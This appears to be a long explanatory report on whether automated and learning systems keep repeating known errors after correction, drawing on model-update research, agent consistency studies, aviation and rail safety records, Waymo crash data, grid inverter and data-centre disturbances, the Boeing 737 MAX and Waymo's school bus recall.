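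*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an example correctly but misclassifies slightly and deliberately altered versions of it that the old model classified correctly. A test that uses only the recorded example would not detect these new errors.

Engineers can check whether a correction is too narrow by withholding some variants of the error from training. The water company could train its model on frozen and drifting sensors, then test it on a receiver that alternates between two old values. If the model fails, it has probably learned the recorded cases but not how to recognise unreliable readings in general.

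### Giving an agent a memory of its failures

Engineers can also try to correct a language model without retraining it. After a failed task, the model or a person writes a note about what went wrong and what to do next time. When a new task arrives, a program searches the stored notes for similar cases and adds the best matches to the model's instructions. The model's weights stay the same, so a new note cannot cause the kind of forgetting that retraining does. Engineers can also read, edit or delete the notes. But a note may give the wrong cause, the search may miss it, or the model may repeat the error even when the note is in its instructions.

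An experiment by Jesse and colleagues comes close to testing the last problem. They put the known bug and its fix into the instructions for Davinci, a Codex model, as if a search had found the right note. Davinci then wrote the fix 6,055 times, up from 2,267, but it also wrote the bug 6,565 times, up from 4,452. A note that quotes an error apparently gives the model something to copy. When the researchers instead added a comment describing the corrected code, Davinci wrote fewer bugs (5,329) than it did with the quoted bug and fix, but also fewer fixes (5,149). Codex is old, and newer models may make better use of such notes.

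General warnings have a limited effect even on recent models. Sun and colleagues told their agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. This narrowed the gap between the agents' performance in sound and flawed C and C++ projects, but every agent still did worse in the flawed ones. When later asked to review the vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step might therefore catch some of these errors. However, the researchers asked only about flawed code, so they did not measure how often a reviewing agent would raise false alarms.

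Neither experiment followed an agent as it built up notes over months, and an operator would need results from such a test before relying on the notes. A fair test would also have to rerun the same agent without its notes, because agents sometimes pass a task they have just failed even without notes.

### Running the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed or fail by running each task five times. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks. For each task they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, then averaged the results. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, because the score measures consistency rather than correctness. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

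All 15 models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Their overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The score also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts success. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from mid-2026, so the results do not cover later releases such as GPT-6 Astra.

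Some variation between an agent's runs remains even when engineers turn off deliberate randomness, because small rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can change the result. A systematic fault may therefore appear in only some runs, so recreating the situation once may not trigger the failure.

A correction is hard to check when an agent fails only some of the time. Suppose an agent fails a task one time in five and its runs are independent. Even if engineers change nothing, it will pass the next attempt 80% of the time and five attempts in a row about 33% of the time. The engineers would need to see 14 successes in a row before an uncorrected agent had less than a 5% chance of producing the same streak (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%).

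### From the laboratory to the plant

Laboratory experiments are a good way to identify causes. Sun and colleagues kept the task the same, so they could conclude that the surrounding code caused the fall from 91% to 42%. Forgetting and negative flips result from how engineers train neural networks, so there is good reason to expect them in a network that runs pumps as well as in one that sorts images.

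The rates are much harder to transfer, because they depend on how often each situation arises in operation (the operational profile). Suppose each of the 300 cases that the update fixed represents a situation that arises once a year in the plant, and each of the 200 that it broke represents one that arises once a month. The update then prevents 300 errors a year and causes 2,400, even though it improved the test score. Researchers also know the right answer to each test case, whereas engineers in a plant cannot add an error to the test set if a backup has hidden it.

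A utility can make its tests more realistic by feeding its own operating logs to each new version of a system before installing it. This works well for a model that only classifies readings or raises alarms, but less well for one that controls equipment. If the old version left a pump running and the new one stops it, every later reading in the log reflects tank conditions that would not have occurred under the new version.

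## Accident rates before and after automation

Accident records show what happened after a machine was put into use, which a laboratory test cannot. If one kind of accident became rarer after a machine took over a task, or began to protect the person doing it, the machine may be the reason. However, as with the airlines' long-term improvement, other changes in the same years, which statisticians call confounders, may have contributed.

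Ground-proximity warning in airliners and automatic train protection both have records going back decades. Both follow fixed rules and leave a person in control until something goes wrong.

### Ground-proximity warning in airliners

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into a mountain without realising it is there, which the industry calls controlled flight into terrain. Aviation Today (2006) describes two cases. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus landing at Strasbourg confused the settings for flight path angle and descent rate, and the aircraft descended too steeply. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia selected a distant radio beacon with the same name as the one they wanted. The errors had little in common, but both aircraft hit high ground, so a device that detects the ground can guard against both errors without having to identify either one.

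In the early 1970s, Don Bateman, an engineer at Bendix, connected a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, to a recorded voice that called out warnings such as "Pull up" as the aircraft passed preset heights. The pilot still had to respond. Because the altimeter could not detect terrain ahead, the warning could come late where the ground rose steeply. A later version, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), also compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns of high ground ahead.

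The United States has required the original ground proximity warning system in airliners since 1974. The International Civil Aviation Organization required it on larger commercial aircraft built after 1 July 1979, according to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*. The early results disappointed regulators. A later review by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, still ranked controlled flight into the ground as the largest cause of accidents and attributed more than 2,000 deaths to it.

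The newer version did better. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, told an American aviation safety group that no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had ever had such an accident. That record is impressive, but calculating a rate also requires the number of flights, and the newer device had then been in service for less than ten years. The Flight Safety Foundation cites International Air Transport Association figures showing that heavier aircraft had 42 fatal accidents of this kind worldwide between 2008 and 2017, which killed 892 people. It also cites an Airbus analysis that found a significant decline in the rate between 1997 and 2017.

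*Did Technology Improve Safety* found that these accidents increased as aviation grew, and that the situation improved once commercial aircraft had to carry the device. Most of the accidents involved general aviation, such as private flying, where the requirement did not fully apply. General aviation is only a rough comparison group, because private pilots also differ from airline crews in training, equipment and the airfields they use.

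Uniting Aviation credits the fall in accidents to a generation of aircraft that introduced electronic displays and better navigation along with the warnings. According to FlightGlobal, some airlines also began monitoring data from routine flights, and analysts saw a measurable difference in safety between Western airlines that had done so for years and those that had not.

Evidence from individual flights avoids some of this uncertainty. Bateman, by then chief engineer at Honeywell, which made the newer device, recorded more than 30 incidents in which it gave crews a timely warning. Nobody can know how many of those flights would otherwise have crashed, and Honeywell had a commercial interest in the answer. Still, each incident links a warning to a crew that was too close to the ground, which a falling accident rate does not. It is reasonable to conclude that the device prevented accidents,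 but not that it caused the whole decline.

### Automatic train protection in Britain

Train drivers sometimes pass a red signal, which British railways call a signal passed at danger. Automatic train protection (ATP) monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop in time. Most of Britain's main lines have a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). At equipped signals, it brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The rail regulator ORR's *Overview of health and safety performance on Britain's railways in 2014-15* says the TPWS programme was completed in 2003.

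Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, listed every fatal collision, derailment and overrun from 1967 to 2019 and judged whether ATP could have prevented each one. The list leaves out most collisions with road vehicles. The table groups Evans's counts into longer periods.

| Period | Billion train-km | Preventable by ATP | Rate per billion train-km | Not preventable by ATP | Rate per billion train-km |
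|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1981 | 6.56 | 21 | 3.2 | 28 | 4.3 |
| 1982–1991 | 4.14 | 7 | 1.7 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 1992–2001 | 4.60 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

If the preventable accidents had continued at their 1992–2001 rate, Britain would have had about nine between 2002 and 2019. The chance of having none would have been about one in 6,000, so the risk almost certainly fell.

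It is harder to show that train protection caused the fall, because accidents that ATP could not have prevented also fell by about four fifths. If the preventable ones had fallen by the same proportion for the same reasons, Britain would have had about 1.6 of them after 2001, with about a 20% chance of having none. With so few accidents, the device's benefit could have been large or modest.

Some of the other reasons are known. Rail Engineer reports that broken rails fell from about 750 a year to 150 after the Hatfield derailment, as inspection and rail grinding improved. Operators also finished replacing their old Mark I coaches in 2005. Evans counted only fatal accidents, so stronger coaches could lower the count by preventing all the deaths in an accident. Evans found no statistically significant difference in deaths per fatal accident between the older and newer coaches, but that comparison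 leaves out accidents that killed nobody.

The record also turned out better than Evans had expected. After the Paddington collision in 1999, Evans warned that missed signals would cause collisions or derailments every year, with many deaths, even with TPWS, unless the railway took further measures (*Warning of more train signal deaths*, Liability Risk and Insurance). Evans's list ends before the fatal derailment at Carmont in 2020, which RAIB, the rail accident investigator, mentions in its annual report for 2022.

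ORR's *Signals passed at danger* reports that drivers still pass red signals many times a year, although serious incidents and the risk from passed signals have fallen greatly since TPWS arrived. *Train operations*, from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, shows the number of passed signals rising over the three years to 2023/24. Rail Engineer describes how, at Wootton Bassett, a steam locomotive equipped with TPWS passed a red signal protecting a junction that another train had just cleared. The error therefore continues, but the kind of accident it can cause has become very rare. TPWS reduces the harm from drivers' errors but does not teach drivers or their employers to avoid them.

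### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars replace the driver instead of assisting one. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows below are calculated from the company's percentages and differences.

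| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| *Injury crashes by type* | | | |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
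| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance alone cannot explain differences this large. If the benchmark is exact, the counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious injuries and 79% to 85% for all injuries. But the difference is not statistically significant for head-on crashes in which airbags deployed, with 9 recorded against 13 expected.

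The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark, which comes from police reports and mileage estimates in the counties where Waymo operates. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be lower than the benchmark, by about 74%.

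Waymo's researchers designed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, using crash reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in a study led by Eric Teoh. *Rise of the machines* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 such crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

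The results varied greatly by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two crashes at their average rate across the study. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes count as reportable. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own analyses.

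The researchers had to judge from the operators' written accounts which Waymo crashes a human driver would have reported. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort than data on human drivers. The written accounts may also omit relevant details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model sort reports from all American operators of driverless cars by a similar rule. Of the 512 crashes in which the operator had named a police agency, the model classed 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the written account did not mention the police.

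A police visit does not by itself make a crash reportable, and the IIHS researchers may have missed fewer cases. But if they missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true count would be 128 instead of 64, against about 203 expected, and the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 37%. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are less prone to this problem because operators record them in separate fields of the report.

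Another objection is that driverless cars often have no occupants who could be injured. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes studied for human-driven cars and 28% of those for driverless cars, but in 44% of the driverless crashes with a person aboard. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang's study is a single-author preprint, this part of it covers only 167 driverless crashes, and it measures injuries per crash, not per mile. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Since crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with injuries, empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

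Critics question comparing Waymo with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It points to a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with human drivers also applies only to the places studied. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

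### Fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to settle whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo acknowledges this and does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three or four fatal crashes. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would still have one or none 11% to 20% of the time by chance.

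The national rate is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads, but comparing Waymo with it shows how much a few crashes matter. If all three of Waymo's crashes with serious injury or death were fatal, its fatal crash rate would be close to the human average, and if none were, it would be well below. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These are simulated results from the company that makes the software, so they do not make up for the limited data from real roads.

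### Learning controllers in plants

Infrastructure operators have given learning controllers much narrower tasks than driving a car. In 2018, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind let a learning system control the cooling in several data centres. It chose new settings every five minutes, the local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. In 2022, a Yokogawa controller ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. Engineers had trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

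These companies publicised their energy savings most, but those savings don't show whether a controller made fewer errors than the operators did, or whether it repeated any. A fair safety comparison would need the hourly rates of alarms, overrides and emergency shutdowns under automated and human control, in similar operating conditions.

Most research on using AI against human error is even further from being used in operation. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024), written for Idaho National Laboratory, reviews 58 studies from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and shipping. It classifies 32 as detecting or analysing errors after they happen and 12 as estimating the risk beforehand. Only 14 aim to work in real time, for example by warning nuclear operators who depart from an emergency procedure. One of the 14 uses reinforcement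 learning to control a nuclear plant while it heats up.

Gursel and colleagues do not count the systems in service, and a system designed to work in real time may not be in use at any plant. They list several obstacles to deployment: plants have few labelled records of real faults for training models, operators may distrust a diagnosis that nobody can explain, and developers need certification before they can install their systems. They conclude that AI can be useful against human error, but their evidence is mainly about what models can predict or classify, not accidents that plants avoided. Their search ended in 2024, was not exhaustive and left out autonomous driving, so it cannot establish how many systems plants use now.

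### Why a lower average can hide a repeated error

An accident rate combines many kinds of error, so it can fall while one of them continues or increases. Suppose human drivers have 40 crashes over a certain distance, none caused by an outdated map. An automated fleet has eight crashes over the same distance, three of them because its software relied on the same outdated map. The crash rate has fallen by 80%, but the fleet has repeated an error that the human drivers did not make.

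Rear-end crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. This is not necessarily because Waymo's software repeats an error, since other drivers probably cause most of these crashes. In more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found about 0.12 cases of a driverless car hitting the vehicle ahead for every case of another vehicle hitting the driverless car (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a human ratio of 1. If driverless cars cause some of these collisions by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

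A breakdown by crash type is too broad to identify a repeated error, as are Haunschild and Sullivan's 23 categories of cause. An injury rate also leaves out errors that hurt nobody, which can include illegally passing a stopped school bus.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. That is sensible for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but an error could disappear in one release and return in a later one without visibly changing the total.

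To find out whether a correction worked, a company has to compare how often the error occurs per opportunity in the versions before and after the correction. For the school bus error, the opportunities are encounters with stopped buses, not miles. British railways already count signals passed at danger separately from the crashes they might cause, so the industry knows that drivers still pass these signals, even though doing so now very rarely kills anyone.

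## Investigations of automated equipment that failed the same way again

Accident investigators can trace an error from its first occurrence, through any correction the owners made, to its recurrence. Accident rates don't show this history. In one of the clearest cases, two nearly identical short circuits in western Texas, thirteen months apart, caused solar plants to cut their output. The equipment in this and the following cases is fixed-rule automation, but correcting a learning system depends on the same five links.

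### How a solar plant rides through a fault

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, so they need an inverter, an electronic device that converts it to the alternating current the grid carries. E&E News' *Why solar ‘tripping’ is a grid threat for renewables* explains that fossil-fuel, nuclear and hydroelectric plants do not need inverters because they generate power differently. Their generators are heavy rotating machines whose momentum carries them through a brief disturbance. An inverter has no such momentum, so its response depends largely on its software and settings.

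A fault on a power grid is a short circuit, which can happen when a failed part connects a line to the ground. It lowers the voltage over a wide area until relays open the circuit breakers on either side and isolate it. American grids run at 60 cycles a second, so a fault that the breakers clear in three cycles lasts a twentieth of a second.

A plant rides through such a dip if it stays connected and keeps supporting the grid, and trips if it disconnects. To prevent equipment damage, an inverter's protective functions shut it down when the measured voltage, current or frequency crosses a set limit. If the limits are too tight, a healthy plant shuts down because of a fault many miles away, and so does every other plant with the same settings that is exposed to the same dip.

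California's grid operator, CAISO, contractually requires new plants to stay online during a fault for 150 milliseconds or the normal time it takes to clear the fault, whichever is shorter. A three-cycle fault lasts 50 milliseconds. CAISO's contracts did not cover the Texas plants, but the comparison shows how brief the disturbances at Odessa were.

### Odessa in 2021 and 2022

The first fault occurred on 9 May 2021 at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas. Breakers cleared it normally, yet solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,112 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, investigated the loss. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) calls it the first widespread loss of solar output of this kind in Texas, but NERC had already analysed several in California, so the industry was already repeating an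 error.

The plants had reduced output for different reasons. Some inverters lost synchronization with the grid's waveform and shut down, others detected a voltage above their limit, and others stayed connected but briefly stopped supplying current.

On 4 June 2022, a similar fault occurred in the same area, and breakers again cleared it in three cycles. The grid lost 2,555 MW, 1,711 MW from solar plants and the rest from conventional generators. The solar loss was 54% larger than in 2021, but developers had connected more solar plants to the Texas grid in the meantime, so the average plant did not necessarily behave worse.

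NERC's report on the second disturbance compares individual plants across the two events. At one, labeled Plant B, engineers had disabled the protective function that tripped the inverters in 2021, but a different function tripped them in 2022. The correction fixed the recorded cause but not the plant's inability to ride through a fault (link 3).

Engineers can easily miss some causes of a failure, because the first protective function to act hides the others. Suppose an inverter has three protective functions that would all trip during the same fault, one after 5 milliseconds, one after 10 and one after 20. The event log will show only the first, since the inverter is already off by the time the others would have acted. If engineers remove one cause after each event, they will need three real disturbances to find all three. To find them sooner, they have to test how the whole plant responds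 to the fault after each correction, not just check that the old cause is gone.

Several other plants had changed nothing in the thirteen months between the faults. Investigators had detected the error, but the correction never reached these plants (link 5). Manufacturers were part of the reason. One told NERC that it would "only make changes to facilities that request the update". A plant owner who had not read NERC's report, or did not see how it applied to them, would not have known to ask. The plants had identical equipment, so it was possible to correct them all at once, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

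At least one plant that had tripped in 2021 made a successful repair, so engineers knew how to fix the fault. The second disturbance is evidence that few plants had received a full correction in time.

### Why studies and commissioning missed the faults

Before a plant connects to the grid, engineers simulate how it will respond to faults, using a model from the plant's developer. NERC has repeatedly found models that did not match the equipment on site. If a model leaves out a protective function, simulations cannot show that function tripping the plant. Many planning studies also use simplified models that do not represent the detailed shape of the voltage wave. Such a study may miss a trip triggered by a spike lasting a few milliseconds, even if the engineers have entered the protective function's settings correctly.

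During commissioning, the tests before a plant enters service, engineers can confirm that the plant produces power and follows commands. They do not short-circuit a transmission line to see whether the plant stays connected, so for many plants the first real test of ride-through is a fault on the grid. Engineers can also compare the installed settings with those in the study, which would catch a mismatch but not an error in the study itself.

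In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered NERC to write new standards for plants with inverters. The standards had to cover data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance during disturbances. The first three concern what engineers know about a plant before or after it fails.

### The western disturbances of 2024

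The losses continued elsewhere. ESIG's *Large Disturbance Events Involving Unexpected Behavior from IBRs* lists NERC reports on events from California in 2020 to southwest Utah in 2023. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) describes four more between March and June 2024. WECC, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, oversees the reliability of the western grid.

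| Disturbance in 2024 | Output lost | Plants or units affected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent, 25 March | 1,046 MW | 28 | Solar and wind |
| Red Butte, 12 May | 532 MW | 8 | Solar |
| Windhub, 20 May | 698 MW | 22 | Mainly wind and batteries |
| Post Fire, 15 June | 934 MW | 37 | Solar, wind and batteries |

In all four cases, the grid's own protection cleared the fault properly. The Windhub disturbance happened after nine in the evening, when solar supplied less than 1% of demand, so the problem is not limited to solar plants. It can affect any equipment that connects through an inverter.

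Automated equipment can lose a correction, which is evidence against the claim that machines do not forget. Some owners had improved their plants' performance during faults by changing the inverters' settings. A later firmware update restored the old settings, which made the plants liable to trip again, and they did so in one of the four disturbances (link 4). A retrained network can lose an old correction in a similar way, but these inverters follow fixed rules. The cause here was much simpler, and an engineer could have found it by reading the settings.

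The same failure is also likely to happen again, because CAISO typically resolves poor performance through firmware upgrades, changes to settings, or both, and a firmware upgrade can erase an earlier correction to the settings. CAISO, NERC, and WECC recommend that owners understand and approve every change in an update. That would help, but an owner can approve an update without knowing that it resets a value. Keeping a list of corrected settings and comparing it with the inverter's settings after every update would be more reliable.

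Many plants had never received the correction. In a March 2023 alert, NERC asked owners whether they had set their voltage and frequency protection based on what the equipment could withstand. Owners had done so for less than a third of the inverter settings they reported. The remaining inverters could trip on disturbances that would not have harmed them. WECC identified 77 such plants in the West and began contacting them in April 2024, between the first and second of the four disturbances. By October, 87% had replied, but the requests were voluntary and a reply did not mean that the settings had been changed.

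CAISO has a stricter procedure. After a large loss, its staff check whether a plant was involved in earlier events and whether its owner is already working on a correction. If the owner does not act, CAISO can send a letter declaring a breach of contract. But these requirements date from 2019 and some older plants are exempt, so CAISO can have the least power to change the oldest settings.

NERC's standards took longer. By February 2017, CAISO had seen eight faults with unexpected losses of inverter-based generation. FERC approved the national ride-through standard in July 2025, more than eight years later. Earlier in 2025, it had approved two related standards, one requiring plants to record disturbances and the other covering how owners investigate and correct unexpected losses. Together, the three standards cover much of the process from detecting a failure to correcting it, and they make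 mandatory what had previously been requested.

### Data centres that leave the grid

While regulators were working on generators, the same kind of problem appeared among customers. Data centres have batteries and backup generators to protect their computers from a loss of power, and their controls can switch to this backup supply when the voltage dips. That is sensible for one building, but if dozens switch at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and voltage and frequency rise.

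In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia dropped about 1,500 MW of demand after a series of faults on one transmission line. Equipment on the line automatically re-energised it several times to check whether the fault had cleared, causing repeated voltage dips. NERC's investigators found that some data centre controls counted these dips and, after three within a minute, moved the building to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. Both automatic systems followed their rules correctly, but neither design had allowed for the resulting loss of demand.

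Two years later, on 22 July 2026, it happened again on a larger scale. Data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance, the largest such transfer in the history of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States (PJM, 2026). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, gives a figure of 3 GW, probably for the same event, and treats the 2024 investigation as an earlier warning of the problem. PJM's control room kept the grid stable both times. The 2026 transfer is a repeated error for the industry, but PJM does not attribute it to a particular setting, so different controls may have caused the two events.

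After the first event, NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, published a paper on the risks in July 2025 and issued an alert that September, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* recounts. It issued another alert in May 2026. But regulators had treated data centres mainly as ordinary customers, so NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to them directly. The industry had detected the error and understood a good deal about its cause, but it could not make every data centre adopt a correction (link 5).

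FERC moved to change this on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss. It ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computational loads, and rules for registering the companies responsible for those loads, by the end of the year. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) notes that FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

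NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's would require computing facilities of 50 MW or more to ride through specified changes in voltage and frequency. New facilities would have to demonstrate compliance before they connect. Existing ones would have a year from the proposed start date of 16 January 2027 or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later.

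PJM believes these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had already been following them. This is plausible, but PJM is also the organisation proposing the rules. Existing sites could lawfully keep their present settings until January 2028. This delay carries some risk because PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. An error that recurs at the same rate per building will remove more demand each time as the number of buildings grows.

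### Conventional generators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional generators, like inverters and data centres, can trip repeatedly. Controls at some of them tripped in 2003 and again in 2007. The recurrence alone does not establish why the first trip failed to prevent the second. Engineers may have misread the first trip, corrected it too narrowly or left some units unchanged. The plant-by-plant comparison at Odessa separates these explanations.

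The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had a much clearer common cause. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

On 28 October 2018, this happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, a surface at the tail, and landed safely. Their report to the maintenance staff left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew and the same faulty sensor. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The first crew's skill had prevented an accident, as the float switch did at the water company, but the information that would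 have identified the danger did not reach the people who needed it (links 1 and 2).

After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised that the false reading had contributed to it. In November 2018, the FAA told airlines to make sure pilots knew how to respond, while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA estimated at the time that, without a correction, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading activated MCAS. All 157 people on board died.

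The sensors probably failed for different reasons, since mechanics had fitted a miscalibrated one to the Lion Air aircraft, while the Ethiopian one failed shortly after take-off. MCAS reacted to both failures in the same way. Replacing a sensor would have fixed one aircraft but left the software fault in the whole fleet.

Between the crashes, the correction consisted of instructions to pilots. Every airline could receive these quickly, but they relied on crews recognising the problem among several simultaneous warnings and acting fast. The Ethiopian crew had received the instructions and did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying, and later switched the motor back on. The instructions were not enough for their situation (link 3). The permanent correction, which compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act,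 had not reached any airline (link 5).

Regulators then grounded the fleet. Of the measures taken in these cases, only this one stopped the error at once, because no aircraft could repeat it while the correction was incomplete. Grid operators can rarely do the same, because disconnecting every solar plant with doubtful settings would cause a larger loss of power than the faults themselves.

### Successful corrections seldom have a case report

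Investigators start from failures, so their reports cannot show how often corrections work. CAISO staff analyze a grid disturbance when it removes more than 500 MW of generation, then check whether plants with inverters account for at least 250 MW of the loss. They identify the plants whose output fell, so a plant that tripped in one year and rode through the next fault would not be among those identified the second time.

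Suppose the owners of 100 plants, each producing 100 MW, correct their settings after a disturbance. If the next fault trips six plants, the loss is 600 MW and investigators write a report about six repeated errors, even though 94% of the corrections worked. If it trips none, there may be no report. Someone who read only the reports would therefore conclude that corrections usually fail.

Case reports are also biased toward large failures. A fault that trips four of the plants removes 400 MW, which is below the threshold, so small recurrences can go unnoticed, as successes can. The reports are therefore good evidence that a particular link can break, but not of how often it does. They also do not compare the equipment with people doing the same job, and no human operator could decide within a twentieth of a second whether an inverter should stay connected.

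To measure how well corrections work, engineers would have to divide the number of errors by the number of sufficiently deep voltage dips at a plant, including those the plant rode through. The disturbance recordings that FERC's 2025 standard requires could supply much of the data, if someone also examines the recordings from plants where nothing went wrong.

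## The Waymo school bus case

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best-documented test of whether a learning fleet stops repeating a known error. Some of them drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and violations continued after the company updated its software to correct the error. Waymo was unusually well placed to fix the problem, because it owns every car and can update them all, and cameras on Austin's buses record violations.

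An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side, while children get on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, told FOX 7 Austin that passing a bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every state. It added that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. In January 2026, Waymo said none of its incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

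### The fault and the remedy

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. After seeing a media report, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

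Waymo explains the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, and drove on to clear the road. According to Waymo, the features existed before this release but had not caused this behaviour.

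If that account is complete, the fault was a negative flip, because an update broke something that had worked. Engineers could have tested the new predictions thoroughly and still missed the fault if they did not also test how the older features responded to them.

Waymo corrected the fault quickly. Its monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and in October its engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. By its account, every affected car had the correction eight weeks after the first known event, whereas some solar plants at Odessa had changed nothing in thirteen months.

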